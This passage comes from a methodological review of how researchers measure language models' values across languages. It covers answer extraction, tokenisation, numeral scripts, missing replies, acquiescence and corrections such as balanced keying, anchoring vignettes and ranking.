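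*Same Judgment, Different Yes* provides a harder test by comparing letters with free sentences, because the models answered separately in each format. The median correlation between the two sets of story scores was 0.92. This suggests that a written letter usually reflects the model's judgment if it stands for a full statement and the researcher balances the wording and order. But the study did not test first-token probabilities or a rating scale. Researchers do not seem to have measured how often first-token and text readings of the same value question disagree in each language.

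The space before the answer can affect first-token reading. Many models have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space before it. Researchers differ over which one they read. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models on a large set of knowledge questions and found that including the space in the token usually improved accuracy on them, by up to 2.5 percentage points. The largest gain on any test was about 11 points. The effect also appeared in five languages besides English.

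Digits were unaffected in the Llama model the researchers checked, because its tokeniser always separates them from the space. The effect on value surveys is probably small, since Labat and colleagues found that the last character of the prompt made little difference to their models' answers.

### Reasoning and repeated sampling

How the software generates a written reply can also create a difference between languages. For *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Jindřich Libovický had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech. The prompt asked either for a number alone or for step-by-step reasoning followed by a number. The software either always chose the most likely next token or sampled one.

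Libovický measured the mean squared difference between the models' answers and the average answers of people in several countries, on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, the difference was 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. The table shows the difference between German respondents and EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, when the model reasoned before answering.

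| How the software chose tokens | English prompt | German prompt | Czech prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 0.142 | 0.393 | 0.442 |
| Sampling | 0.153 | 0.179 | 0.149 |

When the most likely token was taken as the answer, EuroLLM's answers in German and Czech were about three times as far from German opinion as its answers in English. Sampling the answers instead removed most of that difference. The effect was smaller in Qwen 2.5, where the gap between the English and Czech results fell from 0.092 to 0.013. The language differences changed less in the other two models.

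One possible reason is that each model answered the whole questionnaire in a single conversation. Always choosing the most likely token produces only one completed questionnaire, and an early odd answer or misread scale can influence all the later answers. Sampling produces many questionnaires, so one bad start matters less. Libovický found that the average distance stabilized after about 100 samples, while a measure based on the full distribution of answers needed several hundred.

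Few earlier studies had drawn that many samples. Of the 25 that Libovický lists, three used only the most likely reply and seven drew one sample for each question. Five others read the probabilities directly, which avoids sampling error but still has the problems of first-token reading.

Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. When the models sampled their answers in English, it brought three of them closer to American opinion. Mistral's distance fell from 0.041 to 0.022, but EuroLLM's rose from 0.059 to 0.125. Libovický recommends reasoning with at least 100 samples, partly because that combination usually matched people best. But a method that matches people better does not necessarily measure the model's own answers more accurately. The stronger argument for reasoning is that people usually let models write more than a single number, so longer replies are closer to normal use.

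### How tokenisers divide words

A tokeniser divides text into the tokens that a model processes. Most tokenisers learn their vocabulary from text that contains a lot of English, so they divide words in other languages into more tokens. According to *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), the Llama 3.2 tokeniser averages 1.24 tokens per English word and 1.60 to 1.71 per Portuguese, French or Spanish word.

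When a researcher scores the full wording of each option instead of a letter, the number of tokens in each option affects the result. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer phrases tend to score lower. Suppose that "agree" takes two tokens in some language and "disagree" takes four, and that each token has a probability of 0.8. The first option scores 0.8² = 0.64 and the second 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, which become 61% and 39% after rescaling. In a language where both options take two tokens, each would get 50%, so the model would appear more agreeable in the first language.

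The real effect is probably smaller. When the prompt lists the options, a model that has written the start of a label can usually predict the rest almost perfectly. Researchers can also divide by the number of tokens, although that may favour long labels instead. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, models with a tokeniser made for Spanish scored much better on Spanish knowledge questions. But these models were trained from scratch with that tokeniser, so they may also have learned more from the text. No comparable measurement seems to exist for value questions.

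### Letters in another script

Option letters avoid the problem of long labels, but only if the researcher looks for the right letters. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested Jais, a model built for Arabic and English, on 4,927 medical questions in Arabic. The Latin option letters received 47.6% of the probability on average, and adding the matching Arabic letters raised the total to 92.6%.

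Adding the Arabic letters changed the selected answer for 35.4% of the questions in Arabic and none in English. Accuracy in Arabic barely changed (29.7% with Latin letters, 30.8% with both), so a researcher who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem. It would be even harder to notice in a value survey, which has no correct answers.

Jais's apparent preference for option C also depended on which letters were counted. It chose C for 28.5% of the Arabic questions when only Latin letters counted and 59.6% when both scripts did. If C were the middle of a five-point scale, counting only Latin letters would miss more than half of the midpoint responses. The medical results don't show how often this happens in value surveys, but the same mechanism would apply to any questionnaire with lettered options.

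Researchers sometimes fill in probabilities for option letters missing from the returned tokens. Jian and colleagues requested the 20 most likely tokens and kept those that matched an option. They divided the probability not covered by those 20 tokens equally among the missing options, but gave none of them a higher probability than that of the least likely option they had found. If they found no options, they gave every option the same probability.

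That last step could distort a comparison between languages. Suppose a model strongly agrees with a statement in both English and Arabic, but in Arabic it puts all its probability on Arabic letters while the software checks only for Latin ones. On a five-point scale, the software would record 20% for each option and an average of 3, so the model would seem to have no opinion in Arabic. Jian and colleagues do not report how often their software used this step in each language.

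### Numerals and rules for finding the answer

The clearest measurements of errors in reading written replies come from mathematics. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined a popular test of 250 school problems in 11 languages. Its usual scoring program looked for a word such as "Answer" and took the last number after it. The program treated a full stop as a decimal point and removed any zeros after it, so it would turn the French "2.000", meaning two thousand, into 2. It also failed to convert Bengali numerals into the digits 0 to 9.

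The researchers kept the models' replies but replaced the program with one that handled these conventions better. On the original questions, GPT-5's score in French rose from 80.0% to 90.0%. Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 86.4%. The new program did not change any of the 11 models' scores in Russian, Thai or Chinese, or Claude Sonnet 4.5's score in Bengali. The size of the error therefore depended on the language and on how the model wrote numbers.

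A model may reply with the Arabic-Indic numeral ٤ instead of 4, or with the wide form ４ that Japanese and Chinese text often uses, and a scoring program that searches only for ordinary digits will miss both. A common way of standardising characters converts the wide forms but not Arabic-Indic numerals, so a program that relies on it may work in Japanese and fail in Arabic. Persian numerals also have different character codes from Arabic ones, even where they look alike. No one has measured how often these failures occur in value surveys.

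A model might also understand a scale less well when its numbers are in another script. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) tests numeracy in 20 scripts besides ordinary digits, with tasks such as identifying a script, converting a number and doing arithmetic. Poor arithmetic in Thai numerals would be a reason to test a five-point Thai scale with ordinary digits and with words too, though it would not prove that the model misreads the scale, because rating a statement is a different task.

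Grammar can also cause scoring errors. In Japanese, the negative ending comes after the verb stem. The original rule for verdict words in *Same Judgment, Different Yes* matched only *hantai* ("oppose") in the phrase *hantai shimasen* ("I do not oppose"), so it recorded the opposite view. An improved rule that also recognised negative and polite endings disagreed with the sentence judge on 1.2% of Japanese replies to plain questions, down from 12.5%, counting only replies that both could classify.

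Computers normally store right-to-left text, such as Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, in the order in which people read it. A model receives the text in that order, so the direction of writing should not by itself affect the model. But a Latin letter or a range such as "1–5" in an Arabic line can appear in an unexpected position on the screen, so a person checking the prompt may match a label to the wrong option. Text copied from a PDF can also end up in the wrong order. There seem to be no published error rates for either problem in value surveys.

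### Replies in another language

A model sometimes answers in a different language from the question, especially when the instructions and the questionnaire are in different languages. A program that looks for the Arabic phrase for "strongly agree" will then miss the English one. Forcing the model to use a particular language may make the task harder.

*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) measured the second problem in 20 models, using all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese for the instructions, the material and the reply. A reply succeeded only if both its content and its language were correct. The average success rate was 0.829 when the instructions, the material and the reply were all in one language. It fell to 0.795 when only the instructions were in another language, 0.746 when only the material was, and 0.694 when only the reply was.

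These tasks were not value surveys, and the effect was weaker for tasks that needed little writing, so it would probably affect a one-letter answer less than a long explanation. Still, if a researcher translates only the items and leaves the instructions in English, only the non-English prompts mix languages. Keeping each prompt in one language avoids this, but the researcher then has to check the translation of the instructions too.

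### Refusals and missing answers

Researchers often drop replies that they cannot score. This can create a language difference even if the model gives exactly the same answers in both languages. Suppose a model answers a statement 100 times in English and 100 times in Arabic, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Answer | Replies in each language | Scored in English | Scored in Arabic |
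|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3.5** | **3.5** | **4.0** |

In this invented example, the model writes a bare number when it agrees or is neutral, but explains its answer in a sentence when it disagrees. The program can score the English sentences but misses the Arabic ones. Dropping the 20 missing replies raises the Arabic average by half a point and net acquiescence, the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, from 0.40 to 0.75. This makes the model falsely appear to agree more readily in Arabic than in English.

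The result depends on which replies are missing as well as how many. If the program missed a fifth of the replies at every point on the scale, the average would stay at 3.5. Replacing the missing answers with 3 would not solve the problem here either, because it would give an average of 3.8.

A safer approach is to calculate the lowest and highest possible averages. The 80 scored Arabic replies add up to 320. The average would be 3.4 if all 20 missing answers were 1, and 4.2 if they were all 5. Since the English average of 3.5 lies within that range, the data do not show a language difference.

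Refusals need to be treated separately because they may be the model's real answer. In most of the invalid replies that Röttger and colleagues examined, the model stressed that it had no opinion. If a model declines to judge abortion in German but not in Hindi, dropping the German refusals would hide the main difference between the two languages. Reporting the number of refusals, unclear replies and program failures separately for each language would show which of these accounts for the missing scores.

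The answer format also affects how many replies can be scored. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, models took a clear side in 99% of the "yes" and "no" openings, 99% of the lettered answers and 85% of the free sentences. In most of the remaining free sentences, they took both sides, added conditions or took no position. The study left the unclear replies out of its scores, so its free-sentence profiles describe only replies in which a model took a clear side. The profiles would not show whether a model qualifies its answers more often in one language than in another.

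### Language differences without written replies

Researchers can test how much these reading problems matter by using a model that writes nothing. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, studied the decision model Jev, which cannot refuse, reply in the wrong language or write a numeral that a program fails to recognise. They gave it Hofstede's 24-item questionnaire on cultural values in English and Arabic, with matched Saudi and American personas.

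The language still affected how much Jev's Saudi and American personas differed. Measured along the direction of the difference between the two countries' published scores, the difference between the personas was 87% as large as the published one in English and 62% as large in Arabic. Switching the items from English to Arabic lowered this figure by 29.5 percentage points, while switching only the persona description lowered it by 3.9 points, which could be due to chance.

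On some items, the national difference almost disappeared in Arabic. In English, Jev's Saudi personas agreed more strongly than its American ones that people should never break an organisation's rules, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. In Arabic, the gap was 0.06. Without a persona, using Arabic moved the answers in the direction expected for Saudi respondents on only one of six dimensions in the main version of the test.

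Errors in reading replies therefore cannot explain every difference between languages, and they cannot explain why the Arabic items reduced the contrast between the personas. Asseri and Asseri used a single Arabic translation, so the cause could be how Jev handles Arabic or the wording of those items.

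## Removing response style from scores and from comparisons with people

Reading a model's whole sentence instead of its first word corrects many misread yes/no answers. But it does not show whether a model that wrote "strongly agree" holds a strong opinion or tends to agree with everything. Researchers have to change the questionnaire or adjust the scores to separate the two. Survey researchers developed most of the methods for people, and some of their assumptions are doubtful for language models.

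### Balanced keying

Suppose a model rates two opposite statements many times in each of two languages, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The forward-keyed statement is that hard work is important, and the reverse-keyed one is that it is unimportant.

| | Language A | Language B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed average | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Reverse-keyed average, before flipping | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
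| Content score: 3 + (forward − reverse)/2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Agreement shift: (forward + reverse)/2 − 3 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

With only the forward-keyed statement, the model would seem to value hard work more in language A, by 0.4 points. With only the reverse-keyed statement, flipped for scoring, it would score 3.6 in A and 4.0 in B and seem to value hard work more in B. Together, the statements give a content score of 3.9 in both languages, so the only difference is that the model agrees more readily in A.

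This calculation assumes that the tendency to agree shifts both answers equally, and that the model understands the reversed statement. The second assumption may fail. In the audit *Probable but Not Valid*, the excess agreement of several models came almost entirely from reverse-keyed items. For example, if a model's real answer to a reversed statement is 2, but in one language it overlooks the reversal a quarter of the time and answers 4, its average rises from 2.0 to 2.5. Its content score then falls by 0.25 and its agreement shift rises by 0.25. The model would look less committed and more acquiescent in that language, although it had only misread some statements. Wording the reversed statement as an opposite view, without a "not", should reduce this risk.

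Balanced keying also leaves extreme responding in the score. If a model's answers in one language are all a fifth further from a midpoint of 3, a content score of 3.9 becomes 4.08. Many value surveys also have too few reverse-keyed items to balance. A researcher can write new ones for the model, but will have no human answers to compare with the model's.

### Averaging over orders and wordings

Listing the options in both directions and averaging the answers cancels a preference for the first or last option, as long as the preference shifts the answer equally in both directions. Near the ends of the scale it can't, because the answer has less room to move one way than the other. Suppose a model answering on a scale of 1 to 5 always moves one step from its real answer towards the last option listed. If its real answer is 3, it gives 4 in one order and 2 in the other, and the average is correct.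 If its real answer is 5, it gives 5 and 4, for an average of 4.5. Averaging therefore makes strong opinions look milder, and the effect is larger in languages where the model's preference for a position is stronger.

A model that chooses purely by position will average exactly 3 over the two answer orders, which looks like a neutral opinion. Researchers can detect this by reporting the difference between the scores from the two orders alongside the average. Averaging over orders does not remove acquiescence.

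The same approach works for wording. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey item and pooled the answers. Models sometimes answered differently when the prompt capitalised "God" or changed the spelling of "organisation". They also chose "somewhat important" more readily than "moderately important". Pooling made the results more stable, but it can only remove effects that vary among the paraphrases. If every English version uses "important" and every Japanese version uses a stronger word, the difference remains. It is also difficult to match the sets across languages because some variations, such as capital letters, don't exist in Japanese or Arabic.

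### Standardising within the respondent

Researchers can try to remove response style from answers they have already collected by standardising them. In her 14-country study, Harzing subtracted each student's average answer and divided by the standard deviation. Researchers often standardise across the whole questionnaire, but she standardised each topic separately because otherwise a student's answers about jobs would have affected their scores on cultural values.

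In the two-language example, subtracting the average gives +0.9 and −0.9 in both languages, the same result as balanced keying. This works here because the statements are opposites, so their average should be 3 whatever the model's opinion is. If all the items are forward-keyed, their average reflects opinions as well as style, and subtracting it removes both.

For example, a model might rate the importance of three things like this:

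| | Answer in A | Answer in B | A, average subtracted | B, average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 4 | 4 | +1 | 0 |
| Work | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Religion | 2 | 5 | −1 | +1 |

Only the rating of religion differs between the languages, by 3 points. Subtraction reduces that difference to 2 points and makes family and work each seem 1 point less important in B. If the model instead really considered all three 1 point more important in B, subtraction would erase the difference.

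Dividing by the spread can erase differences too. In the answers 3, 3, 3, 4, the last is one step above the others, and in 1, 1, 1, 5 it is four steps above, but its standardised score is 1.73 in both. This is a particular problem for models that use little of the scale, because a single stray answer can look like a strong preference. Some models in the personality study by Meyer and colleagues gave every statement the same number, so their answers have no spread and cannot be standardised.

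Harzing and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell how much of a high average is acquiescence and how much is strong opinion. They cite advice to standardise only when a questionnaire covers many different subjects and there is a good reason to treat differences in the average as bias. A safer method for models would be to estimate the average and spread from a separate set of unrelated items and use them to adjust the answers about values. But this still assumes that the model's average opinion on those items is the same in both languages.

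### What counts as one respondent

Standardising within a respondent requires knowing which answers belong to the same respondent. This is obvious when a person fills in a form, but a model may answer each question in a separate call, a new request with no memory of the others. If each call were treated as a respondent, each respondent would have only one answer, and subtracting the respondent's average would turn every answer into zero.

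Researchers combine a model's repeated answers in different ways. *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, which compares ten models with respondents to the European Social Survey, asked each model every question 20 times and kept the most common answer, so each model counted as one respondent. This makes the results easy to report, but it can exaggerate a small difference between languages. If a model answers 4 eleven times and 2 nine times in English, and the reverse in Spanish, the most common answer drops from 4 to 2, while the average drops only from 3.1 to 2.9.

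When comparing languages, it seems best to treat each combination of model, language and instructions as one respondent. The researcher would average the model's answers to each question across calls, then estimate response style from those averages. A thousand calls would make the averages more precise but would still count as one respondent.

Giving a model many personas does not necessarily produce as many distinct respondents. Wang had two small models play up to 685 people from each of 30 countries. When he repeated one of these simulations, 95% of the variation within countries was random variation between runs, so standardising each persona's answers would mostly have adjusted for noise.

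If the model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation, its answers are more like one person's completed form. But its input then includes its earlier answers, so an odd first answer may affect the rest, and the resulting pattern may look like a response style.

### Anchoring vignettes

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed measuring directly how each respondent uses the scale, to solve problems like one the economist Amartya Sen described in India. Kerala has the highest life expectancy of any Indian state but also the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar has much poorer medical care but the lowest rate of reported illness. People in the two states presumably have different standards for what counts as being ill.

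The method uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate themselves and then rate the people in the vignettes (usually five to seven) on the same scale. In one set, about political influence, Alison and her neighbours lack clean water and support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is going to win. Moses also lacks clean water, but he cannot vote and believes that nobody in government cares. Respondents rate how much say each person has in government, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Alison's situation is the same for everyone, so if two respondents rate her influence differently, they are probably using the scale differently.

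The simplest correction replaces a respondent's self-rating with its place among their ratings of the vignettes. Suppose a model rates how important hard work is to the people in three vignettes and to itself. In language A it gives the people 2, 3 and 4 and itself 4. In language B it gives the people 1, 2 and 3 and itself 3. Its self-rating is one point lower in B, but in both languages it equals the highest vignette rating, so the correction removes the difference.

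King and colleagues make two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves and for the people in the vignettes. Models may not, because training may teach a model to say that it has no personal values, or to describe itself as kind and fair, without affecting how it rates the people in the vignettes. The vignettes would not reveal a shift that affects only self-ratings.

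The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that all respondents understand each vignette in the same way, apart from random error. Between languages, this depends on the translation and may also depend on the names used. King and colleagues recommend changing names to suit the respondent's culture and sex, but a Japanese name might lead a model to associate the vignette with Japan and rate it differently. Calling the people "Person A" and "Person B" in every language would avoid this.

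Researchers do not seem to have tried anchoring vignettes on language models. The vignettes could be useful even without the correction, because a model's ratings of the same vignettes in two languages would show whether it treats the translated labels as equally strong. If the model ranked the vignettes differently in one language, it would probably have misunderstood a description or the direction of the scale.

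### Ranking

Another solution is to avoid rating scales. Harzing and colleagues compared ratings with rankings in 16 countries. Between 2001 and 2003, 1,965 undergraduates rated the importance of 18 features of an ideal job on a five-point scale. In 2005 and 2006, 1,714 MBA students rated 29 features on a seven-point scale. The MBA students also read short scenarios and ranked the best three of seven possible responses to each. In one scenario, a manager hears a superior give clients wrong information about a product and must decide whether to correct it.

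The longer rating scale helped only partly. Midpoints fell from 21.2% to 13.2% of answers and end points from 28.2% to 23.2%. Some of this decrease was inevitable because even random answers would include fewer of both on a seven-point scale. Countries also differed less in their use of midpoints and end points. But the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones hardly changed (57.6 and 56.9 percentage points), so a longer scale does not fix acquiescence.

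Ranking prevents acquiescence, extreme responding and midpoint responding by design, because every respondent has to name one first, one second and one third choice. It also produced more plausible similarities between countries. On a scale where 0 is the most similar pair of countries and 1 the least, the United States was 0.04 from Malaysia and 0.34 from the United Kingdom in the job ratings, but 0.52 and 0.10 in the rankings. The researchers conclude that the ratings grouped countries by response style. However, the rankings and ratings covered different topics, so Americans may resemble Malaysians more in what they want from a job than in how they would manage people.

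Language still affected the rankings. When students answered in English instead of their native language, the average difference between countries fell by 31% for the rankings, 32% for the seven-point ratings and 46% for the five-point ratings. The decrease was significant for only 25% of the ranked responses, compared with 69% of the seven-point items, but the researchers used a different statistical test for the rankings, which may have been less sensitive.

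Ranking does not remove a model's preference for options near the top or bottom of the list. Seven options can appear in 5,040 orders, so a researcher would have to use a random sample of them. Like subtracting the average, ranking cannot show that a model rates everything as more important in one language than in another. Most value surveys use ratings, so there are few human rankings for comparison.

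### Choosing between equally desirable statements

A model can also distort its answers by choosing whatever sounds best, which is called socially desirable responding. Ranking does not prevent this if one option is clearly more admirable than the others. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested a questionnaire in which respondents choose between statements that are about equally desirable.

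The researchers started with 100 personality statements. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated how desirable the described characteristics were 30 times, on a scale from 1 to 9. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, the two models' ratings correlated at .95 with human ratings. The researchers left out two statements about voting and formed 30 pairs from the other 98, each matching statements about two different traits. For example, they paired "Get chores done right away" with "Make friends easily", which both scored 8.07. Scores within a pair differed by at most 0.18 points.

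Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered as 50 invented people with known personalities. The models rated the 60 statements separately on a seven-point scale and judged the 30 pairs on a scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". They did both twice, once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make the best possible impression.

With separate ratings, the second instruction moved every model towards the desirable end of all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With the pairs, only four of the 45 were significant. The pairs gave only half as many answers, which made real shifts harder to detect, but the researchers also report that most of the shifts were much smaller. However, scores from the pairs usually matched the invented personalities less closely than the ratings did, although most of the correlations were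 still at least .50. Having fewer answers may also partly explain the weaker match.

Scoring the pairs requires some care. If the researcher simply gave one point to the trait that won each pair, every respondent would have 30 points in total, and nobody could score high on everything. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model in which each statement has a hidden appeal to the respondent, depending on the respondent's traits. The answer depends on the difference:

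comparison = (appeal of right statement − appeal of left statement)/√2

If the appeals are 1.2 and 0.5, the comparison comes to about 0.5. If a bias toward answers that look good raised both appeals by 1, the comparison would not change. The statements have to be equally desirable so that the bias raises both appeals by the same amount.

To estimate how strongly each statement reflects a trait, the researchers needed many different respondents. They counted each completed questionnaire as a respondent, which gave them up to 900 per format. A survey of one model in two languages without personas would give only two respondents, apart from repetitions. The method also needs new desirability ratings in each language, as Okada and colleagues note, because two statements that are equally admirable in English may not be in Korean. Since the answers are on a seven-point scale, a model can still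 favour the middle, the ends or one side. Showing each pair in both orders would cancel a preference for one side.

The study tested personality and used an explicit instruction to impress, so it is only indirect evidence that the format would reduce unprompted distortion in a value survey.

Another approach lets the model answer in its own words and has software choose the number. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) examines a method that places a written answer on the scale by comparing its meaning with a sample sentence for each scale point. Sample sentences in everyday language worked much better than formal survey phrases. This method avoids the model's habits in choosing numbers, but its writing habits can still affect the score. If a model states the same opinion more forcefully in Spanish than in Japanese, the software may give the Spanish answer a more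 extreme score.

### Human scores contain response styles too

Researchers should correct both the model's scores and people's scores, or neither, because correcting only the model's can create a false difference. Suppose people who speak language A average 4.1 on the forward-keyed statement about hard work and 2.3 on the reverse-keyed one. Their content score is 3.9, the same as the model's. But if a researcher compares the model's corrected 3.9 with the people's uncorrected 4.1, the model will seem to value hard work less.

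Response style can also make a model seem to agree with people. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* measured how closely the ten models' answers matched those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. For each question, the score was:

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer|/number of options

This formula rewards moderate answers. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, a model that always chose the exact centre would score about 0.75, whether the scale had 5, 6 or 11 points. The ten models averaged between 0.58 and 0.75 on the questions they had all answered. The two highest scores, 0.745 and 0.708, came from Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which the main text describes as tending to choose the midpoint. (An appendix names Claude Opus 4.6 instead, which came third with 0.703.) These models' high agreement with Europeans may therefore come partly from avoiding the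 ends of the scale.

The formula also favours people who give moderate answers. If a model answered at random on a five-point scale, its average agreement would be 0.76 with a person who always chose 3 and 0.60 with a person who always chose 5. To see whether this explained their results, the researchers calculated how well an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint would agree with different social groups. Such a model has no opinions, so they interpreted any differences between groups as response style, although some groups may also hold more moderate opinions.

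The imaginary model agreed more with some groups than with others, but these differences did not explain the main finding that real models agreed more with richer, more educated and less religious people. The researchers conclude that response style could still have affected the results for some groups, especially with models that favour the midpoint.

The same baseline would help compare languages, which this study could not do because all its prompts were in English. If a model chose more midpoints in Japanese than in English, its agreement with Japanese respondents could rise even if its opinions were no closer to theirs. The imaginary model's agreement with the same respondents would show how much agreement moderate answers alone can produce.

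Wang shows how the country's name and the response format can make simulated answers appear to agree with national averages. When the prompt gave only a person's gender, age and birth year, the simulated and real country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 across 42 questions. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52, as did giving the country's name alone. Adding more details about the person did not consistently improve the correlation. The simulated answers therefore seem to reflect a general picture of each country rather than the opinions of different kinds of people within it.

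The agreement also depended on how the prompt presented the scale. When the prompt gave only numbers, one model ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions, and on ten of these, higher numbers meant less of what the question asked about. In another test of 22 questions, naming the country made the rankings worse on most questions of this kind when the scale had only numbers. When the prompt described both ends of the scale in words, naming the country improved the rankings on eight of the ten such questions in the main comparison.

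A single overall correlation would have hidden the backward rankings. Across all questions and countries, simulated and real averages correlated at 0.82, mainly because questions with 11 options have higher averages than questions with four or five. The median correlation for individual questions was only 0.44. Averaging the real survey results of neighbouring countries gave 0.55, with less than a third of the error.

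Even a high correlation for each question would not prove that a model had learned people's opinions. Wang notes that the correlation could also come from national stereotypes, online discussion or the way people in each country use rating scales. A model that had memorised published survey averages would reproduce the response styles in them without having learned to answer in those styles.

### Whether a simulated population should copy human response styles

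Some researchers use models to predict how a population would answer a survey. The Lithuanian audits found that these models tend to use less of the scale than people do. Whether they should copy human response styles depends on what the simulation is for.

The case for copying human response styles is strongest when the aim is to predict the results of a real survey or to test a questionnaire before using it. Real respondents will agree too readily with a badly balanced set of statements, and simulated respondents without this tendency would not reveal the problem. Their answers would also lack the correlations that response styles create, such as the one between concern for one's health and ethnocentrism that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe. Response styles also partly reflect real differences in personality, according to He and colleagues, so a simulated population without them would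 be less realistic.

The method in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) copies response style automatically. It generates complete candidate questionnaires and weights them so that the answers to each item match an estimate of how people with the same background answer. The result includes whatever response style is in the estimates, and its accuracy depends on them. The error for individual items, on a measure where 0 means identical distributions, was 0.002 when the estimates were based on real answers that the method would not normally have. It was 0.045 when the researchers shuffled the method's usual estimates among people with different backgrounds.

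The case against copying response style is strongest when the simulation is meant to represent what people want. If people in one country agree with statements out of politeness, a simulation that copies this will overstate their support for any policy that a question describes favourably. Smith and colleagues found that national acquiescence changes with the format, so a style copied from one survey could be wrong for the next. Copying could also turn a weak tendency into a stereotype. Most of the variation in agreement is between people in the same country, so a model that made every Japanese persona reluctant to agree would misrepresent most Japanese people.

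Response style can also hide errors in a model's opinions. Suppose people have a content score of 3.7 and an agreement shift of +0.3, so they average 4.0 on a forward-keyed statement. A model with a content score of 4.3 and a shift of −0.3 also averages 4.0. The model appears to match people, although its opinion and response style both differ from theirs. A reverse-keyed version of the statement would show the difference, since people would average 2.6 and the model 1.4.

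Estimating opinion and style separately would serve both purposes. A researcher would use the content score alone to represent people's views, and add the human agreement shift back to predict survey results. With a content score of 3.9 and a human shift of +0.2, the predicted averages are 4.1 for the forward-keyed statement and 2.3 for the reverse-keyed one. This approach requires human answers to both kinds of statement in the same language and format, which many value surveys do not have.
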